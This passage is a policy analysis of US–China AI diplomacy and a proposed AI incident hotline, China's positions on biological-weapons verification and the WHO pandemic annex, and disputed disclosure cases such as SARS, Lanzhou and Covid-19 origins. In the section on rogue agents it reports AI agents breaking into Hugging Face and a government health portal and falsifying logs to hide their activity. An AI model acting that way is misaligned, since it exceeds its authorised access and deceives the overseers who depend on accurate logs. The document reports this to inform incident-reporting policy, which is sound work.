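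The following day Bessent gave an interview in which he described an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from him:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

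If a general ordered an attack and sent out drones that chose their own targets, the order would satisfy the third version, but the drones' choices would break the first. Whether the attack satisfied the second would depend on whether a single strike counts as a major action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xi's general line about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Until Beijing publishes its own version, other governments should treat the agreement as an American claim about a private conversation.

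Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. He announced them to reporters on 20 November without explaining what they would require or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen that same week, he had said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments therefore have equal reason to doubt each other's promises.

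### Whether the dialogue met in November

In September the Chinese and US governments promised another exchange on AI in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the date was confirmed as 27 November and that the teams had been settling the agenda and participants online and in person. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month.

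By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place, and no official has been identified as its leader. Bessent and He Lifeng would probably have led it, since they led the September session. Technical staff may have met quietly. The leaders' conversation on 19 November may also have served as the promised exchange, but a few sentences between presidents can't replace a meeting of specialists.

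There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet either. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Neither side has named an office to answer calls or published a definition of an incident.

Military talks between the two countries were easier to follow that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But a memorandum on preventing accidents had moved slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Either side could also have caused a delay in the AI talks, so the lack of news about the AI session is weak evidence that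 China was reluctant.

### Why rogue agents led to a hotline

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Hugging Face is an American company, and Australia is an American ally. OpenAI acknowledged what had happened.

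The same accident inside a Chinese power company would be much more dangerous. Chinese engineers would see an intruder working from American computers and covering its tracks, just as they might in an attack by American intelligence. Beijing might retaliate before the American company worked out what its own system was doing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times, warns that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

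The incidents explain the hotline better than they explain the dialogue on AI, which the leaders had agreed to in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. At that time, Bessent was mainly worried about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models. By September he was describing a hotline for dangers such as out-of-control agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

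### What a working channel needs

A government can only warn another about accidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, therefore thinks both countries first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Neither seems to have a complete system. China's guidelines on AI emergencies advise companies to report serious cases, while its binding rules on cybersecurity incidents were written for ordinary breaches of a company's own network. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report accidents, but California requires large developers to report them, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Even 24 hours could be too slow if a power grid is down and the other government suspects an attack.

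The two countries also need a threshold for warning each other. If it is too low, officials will be swamped with minor faults and stop paying attention, but if it is too high, the warning will come after the damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests an earlier trigger, when an agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. This seems more useful for preventing a crisis, because the other side may discover the intruder long before anyone is hurt.

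Deliberate attacks are harder to include. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes them from research accidents. A government has an interest in reporting an accident or a criminal who misuses a model, but it won't report its own spies.

Chinese commentators have asked for similar details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides must define "major risk" and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that the September talks had been too short for specifics, so both sides planned to discuss them in November.

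A crisis channel works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. An AI channel would need technical staff on duty at both ends who can read a log file, and a fast way to reach each country's leader. Sisson thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In China the commerce officials who run the dialogue would need information from the Cyberspace Administration of China, and possibly from the armed forces. In Washington the Treasury would depend on security agencies and companies that it doesn't control.

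China has accepted some notification duties before. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of ballistic missile launches, and it warned several countries before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, according to the State Council Information Office. Giving notice of an escaped AI agent would be harder, because a government plans and controls its own missile tests, whereas the agent would belong to a private company that might not know where it had gone.

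The last requirement is protecting secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on it. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident, so the caller has to provide evidence to be believed, such as the agent's instructions, the addresses it used and a record of what it did. Those records might also reveal the model's methods for finding weaknesses in software, which the other side could copy, and expose flaws in the victim's network. The two governments could agree in advance on a minimum set of records that identifies the agent and helps engineers stop it, but leaves out the model itself and the details of its methods. They could then practise using the channel with invented incidents before a real one occurs.

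## China's record in biological arms control and pandemic talks

None of China's proposals on AI includes inspectors. For biological weapons, however, China officially wants a binding agreement with verification, and it has complained about the lack of one for over forty years. The United States has opposed such an agreement since 2001, so nobody has been able to find out whether China would let inspectors in.

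### The protocol that failed in 2001

When China joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 15 November 1984, it said the treaty did not expressly ban the use of biological weapons, had no effective verification system and provided no strong sanctions. China said it hoped members would correct these defects at a suitable time.

Members tried to correct the second defect in the 1990s, through a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group. By spring 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise protocol of about 200 pages, which would have added four things to the convention:

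- Every member would have had to declare its biodefence programmes, highest-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some work with listed pathogens. The existing yearly reports cover similar ground, but no treaty article requires them.
- Small international teams would have visited declared sites picked at random, although the host government would have decided what they could see.
- A member could have asked for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or a suspect facility, including an undeclared one, subject to a vote by an executive council.
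- A permanent organisation would have run the system, much as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does for chemical weapons.

The negotiators had trouble even agreeing on what inspectors should look for. The convention bans any germ or toxin that a state holds without a peaceful purpose, or in quantities that such a purpose can't explain. The same sample can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The BWC Ad Hoc Group recorded that some delegations thought verification was impossible without definitions of the treaty's main terms, while others objected that any definition would in effect amend the convention.

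In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop the talks. *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), by CBW Events, a specialist service that reports on BWC meetings, notes that a number of delegates had wanted to carry on.

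China's priorities at the time included trade. In March 1997 it submitted the paper *Specific measures to strengthen implementation of article 10 of the BTWC*. Article X of the convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. China and many developing countries thought that Western export controls broke this promise, and wanted the protocol to limit those controls. Specialists usually count China among the governments that were wary of routine inspection visits. Because the United States rejected the final text first, China never had to accept or reject it, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs could later say that it regretted the failure.

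### What China asks for now

In the biosecurity chapter of its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office calls for negotiations on a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". It also supports a dedicated global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. The convention now has only a small support unit in Geneva. China does not explain in the white paper whether the agency's staff could enter a laboratory without the host's consent, or whether they would deal with accidents as well as weapons.

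China's demands on trade are older and more detailed. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed an export control and cooperation regime for biology within the convention, and at the 2022 review conference China submitted another paper on peaceful uses. It has also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, with a resolution that calls for the removal of "undue restrictions" on developing countries. The first version passed in 2021 with fewer than half of the UN's members in favour, and the United States and most of its allies voted against it. China's State Council Information Office says the Assembly has since adopted the resolution twice more by an "overwhelming majority".

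China is not a member of the Australia Group, but says it keeps in contact with the group and encourages it to remain technical and not to interfere with normal trade. China does belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar arrangement for nuclear exports, so it can accept such an arrangement when it is a member.

Linking inspections to trade makes some sense, because a country that has opened its laboratories can argue that suppliers no longer have a good reason to refuse it equipment. But an inspection shows only what a site is doing at the time, and a supplier needs to know what the buyer will do with a fermenter over the next ten years. China's own licensing law lets its officials refuse exports over the same concern about future use, and Beijing has not offered to give up that right.

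### Sincere aim or cheap promise?

The best argument that China is sincere is how long it has held this position. It asked for verification in 1984, when it could not have known that the United States would later block it. According to the foreign ministry, China also submitted a working paper in 2023 or 2024 that described a verification mechanism as the most effective way to ensure compliance. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated the point at the UN in October 2025. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025), he also encouraged members to agree on "possible legally binding" measures, which suggests that China would accept some voluntary ones along the way. China's long experience of chemical weapons inspections makes its position somewhat more credible.

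China has also spent some money on the convention. It has held two workshops for Southeast Asian governments on carrying out the treaty, with Laos in Shenzhen in October 2024 and with Malaysia in Guangzhou in November 2025. UNODA's *China and Malaysia co-hosted the Second Regional Workshop* (2025) reports that China paid for the second, which was attended by more than 70 people from ten Southeast Asian countries, along with staff of 15 Chinese institutions. Participants compared their national laws and practised responding to an outbreak in a country at war. The Wuhan Institute of Virology has separately run eight workshops on laboratory management for developing countries. These workshops are useful and also build goodwill toward China, but other governments learn little from them about China's own laboratories.

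One reason for scepticism is that, as long as Washington refuses a binding protocol, China can support one without preparing a single laboratory for a visit. Its proposals are also vague where details would be burdensome. In the ministry's summary of the working paper, China asks members to discuss "various aspects" of a verification mechanism, and Shen welcomes concrete proposals "from all sides". Neither specifies a number of visits, a notice period or a rule for military sites.

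China's behaviour elsewhere gives more reason for doubt. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) interprets the white paper as an effort to look responsible through selective transparency while avoiding the limits that other powers accept. Her evidence is mostly about nuclear weapons, and she does not discuss the biosecurity chapter. But China would still have to explain why it thinks nuclear transparency should be voluntary and biological transparency legally binding. One possible explanation is that it expects biological inspections never to happen. A more charitable one is that it sees its nuclear secrets as vital to deterrence and has no comparable biological secrets.

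In November 2022, Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. China was the only other member to vote in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. China's vote fits either view of its record. Supporting an investigation aimed at its main rival is much easier for China than accepting one at home.

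China probably wants a protocol, but a mild one. If hosts decided what inspectors saw, as in the 2001 draft, and exporting countries had to relax their export controls in return, China would gain more than it gave up. China could show on its own that it would accept stricter terms. France and Germany have invited foreign experts to visit sensitive laboratories, and China could do the same. It could also publish a draft with specific numbers and state whether its military laboratories would be open to visits.

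### The Working Group

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in December 2022, when the ninth review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that members had not formally discussed it for 20 years. The mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". It covers seven subjects:

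1. International cooperation and assistance under Article X
2. Scientific and technological developments
3. Confidence-building and transparency
4. Compliance and verification
5. National laws and practice
6. Help for a country that suffers a biological attack
7. The convention's organisation and finances

Members did not finish by the end of 2025, as they had hoped, but they have moved faster since. At the start of the February 2026 session, delegations had agreed or provisionally agreed on about 60% of the draft report. By late August they had reached 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These figures overstate how close they are to a deal, because the remaining paragraphs are the hardest and none of the text binds any delegation until they agree on all of it.

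The draft would give the convention two new mechanisms, one for assistance and one for scientific advice, and set up another working group on compliance and verification. The best possible result in the near term is therefore more talks about verification, without inspectors. The scientific mechanism may matter more for catastrophic risk. It would have a committee of up to 25 experts and could create temporary groups on urgent topics. The chairman, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

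Russia and Iran wanted the experts' advice to go to the review conferences, which meet every five years. Britain objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value. Delegations later agreed that members should get a report every year and that each review conference should get a compilation. With annual reports, experts could warn governments about a new AI tool soon after it appeared.

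### Transfers and verification

Transfer controls were probably the hardest subject in August, because some importing countries want a way to challenge exporters' refusals. Meyer gave the problem to a small group led by India and Norway, which reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". On the last day delegations agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers by recalling what earlier review conferences had accepted, but they settled only one of its two sub-paragraphs. This narrowed the dispute without resolving it.

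Delegations split differently over verification. In February the United States proposed limiting the future group's work to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), many delegations resisted. Some wanted to verify Article X too, so that members could be held to account for refusing to share technology as well as for making weapons. In August a compromise based on the wording of Article I settled nearly all of the verification section but left open whether future measures could be legally binding.

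The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for biological weapons, but the United States has since continued to question the words "legally binding". CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) asks how a shared system could learn from secret intelligence without leaking it, and why governments would trust a verdict that nobody could explain. Software might help analysts spot odd patterns in trade or research, but it could not show what happens inside a closed laboratory.

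| Party | Verification | Trade and assistance | Conduct in the 2026 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Wants a binding protocol; accepts further talks first | Wants fewer export restrictions | Flexible on wording, and offered compromise text |
| Russia | Also wants a binding protocol | Wants peaceful assistance kept separate from help after an attack | Withheld agreement on text already settled informally |
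| United States | Wants talks limited to the bans on weapons | Wants to keep control of exports; opposed funding from non-members | Opposed several widely supported passages |
| Developing countries | Many want protocol talks to resume | Many want more assistance and fewer refused licences | Most support the package; Iran has objected repeatedly |

Developing countries do not act as one bloc. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, says many of them repeated decades-old calls for a binding protocol, while several Western states wanted progress without one. But in Geneva, India drafted compromises on transfers, Niger and Cuba argued for fair regional representation among the experts, and Iran reopened arguments that others considered settled.

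China has been one of the easier delegations to work with, at least in public. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of one August meeting, it accepted two competing phrases on gender balance and suggested a way to merge duplicate paragraphs. Russia reworded the suggestion, and the meeting adopted it. These were small matters, and China was less flexible on the Tianjin guidelines, a Chinese-backed code of conduct for scientists. It refused any wording weaker than "acknowledge", while the United States wanted to delete the reference.

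CBW Events names only Russia and Iran as objecting to the overall direction of the talks. Russia has also blocked substantive discussion at the convention's annual meetings since 2022 because of a dispute over observers' rights. China may have some influence over Russia, since the two have issued joint statements on strengthening the convention. The public sessions don't show whether China has tried to use that influence.

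The Working Group's tenth and last session is due to run in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The members' annual meeting follows on 14 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Any recommendations from the Working Group will need that conference's approval. Meyer wants the conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, since the next one is not until 2032.

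A failure in December would do serious damage. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" and that members would not repeat it. Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. That treaty contains no promise of peaceful cooperation, so the dispute over transfers would not arise there. China would lose its main argument for freer trade, and its reaction to such a move would show which half of its position it values more.

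### The Pandemic Agreement

The same exchange of openness for technology has delayed the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. Governments adopted the agreement in May 2025 with China's support, but left its most contentious part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would receive some of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them.

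An earlier dispute explains why sharing virus samples is tied to access to the vaccines made from them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments agreed on a system for pandemic influenza in 2011, but it does not cover other viruses.

Under Article 12 of the new agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their output of relevant products available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of this and sell the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, notes that negotiators have not yet defined a participating manufacturer. Manufacturers would take on the obligation through contracts with WHO, so its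 reach depends heavily on which companies sign.

Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, May 2026, and a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027, and governments now hope to adopt the annex in May 2027. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt it.

UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes the African Group's proposal, under which countries or regions would keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional hub for access and another with WHO on benefits. This would protect poorer countries from sharing samples for nothing, but a company that needed to act quickly would have to complete two negotiations before starting work.

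China has generally sided with developing countries on benefit-sharing and has stressed national sovereignty. Its detailed demands are hard to determine because much of the negotiation is private and regional groups make most of the public statements. Its interests also conflict. A new virus could emerge in China, which would then have to share it. But Chinese companies were also among the largest exporters of covid vaccines, and under the annex they might have to set aside a fifth of their production. The strong benefit-sharing that China's allies want would therefore place a burden on China, at least if its companies took part.

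### What sharing would change

The International Health Regulations already oblige a government to report a serious outbreak, but not to hand over the virus. Scientists anywhere can use a virus's genetic sequence, which is a text file, within hours to design a test. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of the sequence's publication, without a sample from China. But researchers need the live virus to check whether antibodies stop it, to infect test animals and to make the older type of vaccine that China's largest producers used. Sending samples also requires permits, couriers and secure laboratories, so a government can delay for months without openly refusing.

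The State Council Information Office lists sharing the complete coronavirus genome among China's contributions to the world, but how promptly China shared it is disputed. A binding annex would at least give other governments an agreed standard for judging such a delay, which they lacked in 2020.

Wider sharing also carries a risk, because a published sequence helps anyone who wants to order the virus's DNA. Open databases are therefore safer if DNA suppliers screen their orders. Requiring users to register would make it easier to trace misuse and collect benefits, though it could slow down honest scientists in an emergency.

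The annex would also help only after a government had found the pathogen and acknowledged it. WHO would still have no right to enter a country and take its own samples. The United States, which says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, would be outside the system unless American companies joined by contract.

China's participation would therefore matter more than it would have a few years ago. Signing the agreement would be only modest evidence of commitment, since it also needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Contracts between WHO and China's big vaccine makers would be better evidence, because they would commit named companies to deliver doses when Chinese citizens might want them too.

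## Disputed cases of disclosure and compliance

Agreements on outbreaks or weapons rely on governments to disclose embarrassing information. Analysts who doubt that China would do so usually cite a few well-known cases. The Chinese government disputes the analysts' interpretation of most of these cases, and the evidence that would settle several of them has never become public.

### SARS, and the infections in a Beijing laboratory

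The first known SARS patient fell ill in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. Provincial experts described the new pneumonia in a report in January 2003, but officials classified it as top secret, so few hospitals could use it. China told WHO about 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February, after rumours had reached the agency. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected guests who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

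In early April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had only 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that a single military hospital had about 60. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and removed Zhang and the mayor. SARS killed 774 people worldwide, 349 of them in mainland China.

The two sides largely agree on these facts. A deputy health minister admitted on the day of the dismissals that the ministry had been unprepared and its reporting weak. Military hospitals contributed to the problem by not reporting to the civilian authorities. China broke no international rule, because at the time governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 24-hour reporting duty in today's International Health Regulations dates from 2005, and SARS was a major reason for it.

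A year later, two researchers at the Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of the national disease-control centre, caught SARS separately. One travelled home to Anhui province while ill and infected her mother, who died. Nine people fell ill in all. Chinese investigators mainly blamed experiments with virus that staff wrongly believed they had killed. The government announced the first suspected cases in late April 2004, about a month after the first researcher's symptoms began. By July it had punished five officials, including the centre's director. Laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan had also caught SARS in 2003, so the accident is weak evidence about China specifically. The quick announcement suggests that the dismissals of 2003 had made officials more afraid of hiding an outbreak than of reporting one, at least for a while.

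### The Lanzhou leak

In July and August 2019, a factory in the northwestern city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant while making a brucellosis vaccine for livestock. Live bacteria escaped in the waste gas, and the wind carried them over a veterinary research institute and nearby homes. Nobody raised the alarm until late November, when people at the institute tested positive.

By the end of December local authorities had named the factory as the source and counted 181 infections at the institute. They withdrew the factory's licence for the vaccine in January 2020, and the factory apologised in February. But the city did not publish a figure for the wider population until September, when it reported 3,245 infections. By the end of November the number had passed 10,000.

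Local officials disclosed the cause of the brucellosis outbreak within weeks but its scale only after nine months. It is unclear how much of that delay was concealment and how much was slow testing during the Covid-19 epidemic. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people, which kept the harm local. For catastrophic risk, the delay is less worrying than the fact that a factory leaked live bacteria for about four weeks without anyone there noticing. If the germ had spread easily between people, even an honest government would have learned of the leak too late.

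### The first weeks of Covid-19

The table compares what people in China knew with what the authorities disclosed.

| Date | Inside China | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 27–30 December 2019 | Wuhan doctors report a cluster of pneumonia; a commercial laboratory reads most of the virus's genome | Internal health notices leak online |
| 31 December | Experts from Beijing arrive in Wuhan | The city announces 27 cases and says it has found no clear spread between people |
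| 3 January 2020 | Police reprimand the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues; the health commission restricts publication and tells laboratories to hand over or destroy samples | China reports 44 cases to WHO |
| 5 January | Several laboratories, including state ones, have the full genome | Nothing about the genome |
| 11–12 January | Officials order the Shanghai laboratory that released the genome to close for "rectification" | The Shanghai team's genome appears online through a colleague in Australia; China then shares sequences with WHO |
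| 14 January | The national health chief privately warns provincial officials of a severe threat | Officials still describe the risk of sustained spread as low |
| 20 January | Beijing takes charge of the response | The physician Zhong Nanshan confirms on television that the virus spreads between people |

China maintains that it informed WHO promptly and openly, and that laboratories destroyed samples for biosafety reasons. The biosafety explanation is plausible for small laboratories without the right equipment, but it doesn't explain the limits on publication. The genome case is easier to judge. China did share the sequence, as its officials often point out, but only after state laboratories had had it for more than a week. Scientists abroad could have used that time to start designing tests and vaccines.

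It is harder to establish whether China broke the 24-hour rule, because outsiders can't tell when its officials first judged that the outbreak might be an international emergency. WHO learned of the outbreak from the city's public notice and online reports, then asked China to verify them. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO concluded in 2021 that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also criticised many other governments for wasting February, when they had ample warning.

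### Where Covid-19 came from

The pandemic's origin remains unsettled. The virus could have passed from a wild or farmed animal to people, probably through Wuhan's live-animal trade, or someone could have caught it during research. Many of the earliest known patients lived or worked near the Huanan market, and samples from the market contained both the virus and genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related bat coronaviruses, and in 2018 it was a partner in an unsuccessful American grant proposal to modify such viruses. But no public evidence shows that the institute held SARS-CoV-2 or a virus close enough to be its direct ancestor.

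In early 2021, 17 Chinese and 17 international experts jointly studied the origin of COVID-19 in Wuhan. They called spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". They had no mandate to audit laboratories, and the foreign members received summaries of 174 early cases instead of the full patient records. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said at the time that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. In July 2021, China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of the study, which included laboratory audits.

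WHO had to continue with a different body, an advisory group of 27 experts known as SAGO. The group's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, June 2025) reports that members still lacked much of the information needed to evaluate every hypothesis fully. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. But CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* notes that they could not rule out a laboratory accident.

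One member of the group resigned and three others asked WHO to take their names off the report, according to Global News. Critics quoted by IPS (2025) complained that the report added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found. That is a fair description of the result, but the group could hardly have done better without new data. Its preference for an animal origin also has limited significance, because the published evidence was always likely to cover animals more fully. Researchers have been able to study the market and publish on it, while nobody outside China has been able to audit the laboratories.

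American intelligence agencies are divided too. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart quotes a memo of 17 January 2025 that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. Hart favours a laboratory origin but also reports opposing judgements.

| Agency | More likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
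| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural contact with an infected animal | Low in 2021; current levels partly redacted |

"Low confidence" means that the information is thin or hard to corroborate. The agencies also share much of it, so counting their conclusions as separate votes would be a mistake. According to a second memo that Hart quotes, from October 2023, American intelligence had "no specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its list of unknowns. Evidence is therefore missing partly because of American neglect. German newspapers have reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service reached a much firmer view in 2020, putting the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%.

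In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released 67 more records. She accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of steering spy agencies away from the lab leak theory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*. Fauci has long denied misleading anyone about it. Even Lyons-Weiler, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, concedes in *Tulsi Gabbard Opened the Fauci Files* (2026) that the records identify no infected worker and no time or mechanism for an accident. The records are more relevant to how Washington handled the question than to what happened in Wuhan.

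China's fullest reply is a white paper that the State Council Information Office published in April 2025, twelve days after the White House put up a web page endorsing the laboratory theory. The office relies on the joint study's verdict that a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely" and says China shared its information promptly. It also argues that the search should move next to the United States, where it suggests the virus may have appeared earlier than US officials admit. The white paper contains no new patient records, and the earliest known outbreak is still the one in Wuhan.

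WHO has asked China for several kinds of data that neither it nor its advisory group has received:

- Hundreds of genetic sequences from people who caught the virus early in the pandemic.
- Detailed records of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets and where they came from.
- Information on the research and biosafety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories.

The foreign members of the 2021 study also never got the full records of the 174 early patients. Much of the withheld material could support the animal theory as easily as the laboratory one. Either answer would embarrass Beijing, which had promised after SARS to control the wildlife trade, so its refusal to share the material doesn't point clearly to a laboratory. According to the 2023 memo, quoted by Hart, information that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative before the outbreak would point to a laboratory origin.

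### The American finding on biological weapons

The U.S. State Department reviews other countries' compliance with arms control agreements in an annual report. Intelligence agencies have to concur with the text, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The latest edition that appears to be public is from April 2025 and covers 2024 (U.S. State Department, 2025). The wording of its findings on the Biological Weapons Convention varies greatly by country.

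| Country | American finding |
|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme and is in violation |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is in violation |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes; its activities raise concerns |
| China | "Previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", which raises concerns; unclear whether it eliminated its past programme |

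The U.S. State Department believes China ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production sites in Beijing and Lingbao. China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. If the programme lasted that long, it continued for several years after China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. China has never declared such a programme in its yearly reports, although members have a political commitment to disclose past offensive work. The department's finding about the present is less specific, and the United States does not claim that China has biological weapons or a programme to make them today.

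The State Department places production at the two sites before China signed the convention in 1972. This suggests careless drafting, because the government in Taiwan signed that year and Beijing didn't join until 1984. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the allegation, but the dates matter because only production or stocks after 1984 would have broken Beijing's promise.

The State Department's claim about China's present activities is based on research into toxins, especially those of marine animals, that military medical institutions conduct and China's yearly reports leave out. Such research can be legal, and doctors already use a painkiller based on sea snail venom. Outsiders can't tell medical research from weapons work without knowing the quantities, methods and purpose, none of which the State Department has published. The department also judges that China can probably use public AI tools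 to advance work with weapons applications, but the same would be true of any country with competent biologists.

In the 2024 edition of its report, the State Department said China had "continued to engage" in worrying activities, including the possible development of toxins for military purposes, according to The Washington Times (2024). A year later, the department changed the finding to "previously engaged", though its analysis on the next page still described relevant research in 2024. The softer wording could reflect new intelligence, diplomacy or an editorial change, and outsiders can't tell which.

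China rejects all of these allegations, and its State Council Information Office asserts that the country "always fully and rigorously" meets its obligations under the convention. The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons* records that after the 2020 edition of the State Department's compliance report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "fabricating" issues and posing as a judge of others. The complaint about acting as a judge has some basis, since the accused country has no say in the finding and cannot see the classified evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* also criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence.

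China has passed up chances to answer in private, however. The Washington Times (2021) reports that Chinese officials missed a video meeting on the convention because of unspecified technical problems, and that this was the first time in four years they had not met American officials on the subject. The Washington Times (2022) reports that they did not meet the following year either. The State Department's account of 2024 mentions an American statement about toxins at the chemical weapons organisation, but no bilateral talks with China on the biological weapons convention.

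Toxins don't spread from one person to another, so even a true allegation about them would not show work on a pandemic weapon. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that fears of a biological arms race in the near future are overstated, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their reasons are that states have struggled to find effective military uses for biological weapons and that being associated with them is politically damaging.

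### A treaty with inspectors

Chemical weapons provide the closest comparison, because the Chinese government has had to let inspectors in. By its own count, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, or about 25 a year since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites and 193 were at other declared sites, including places that hold chemical weapons Japan abandoned during the Second World War.

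Inspectors visit China so often largely because it has declared more industrial facilities than any other member, as China's own State Council Information Office acknowledges. China often cites its total number of inspections as proof of openness, but a country with a tenth as many chemical plants could be just as open with far fewer visits. The total does show that Chinese officials and companies have routinely admitted international inspectors for more than 25 years, without the system breaking down over access.

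China declared former chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors could visit them, but it has declared no past offensive programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Either China never had an offensive biological programme, or it was more willing to admit to a past weapons programme when inspectors could check.

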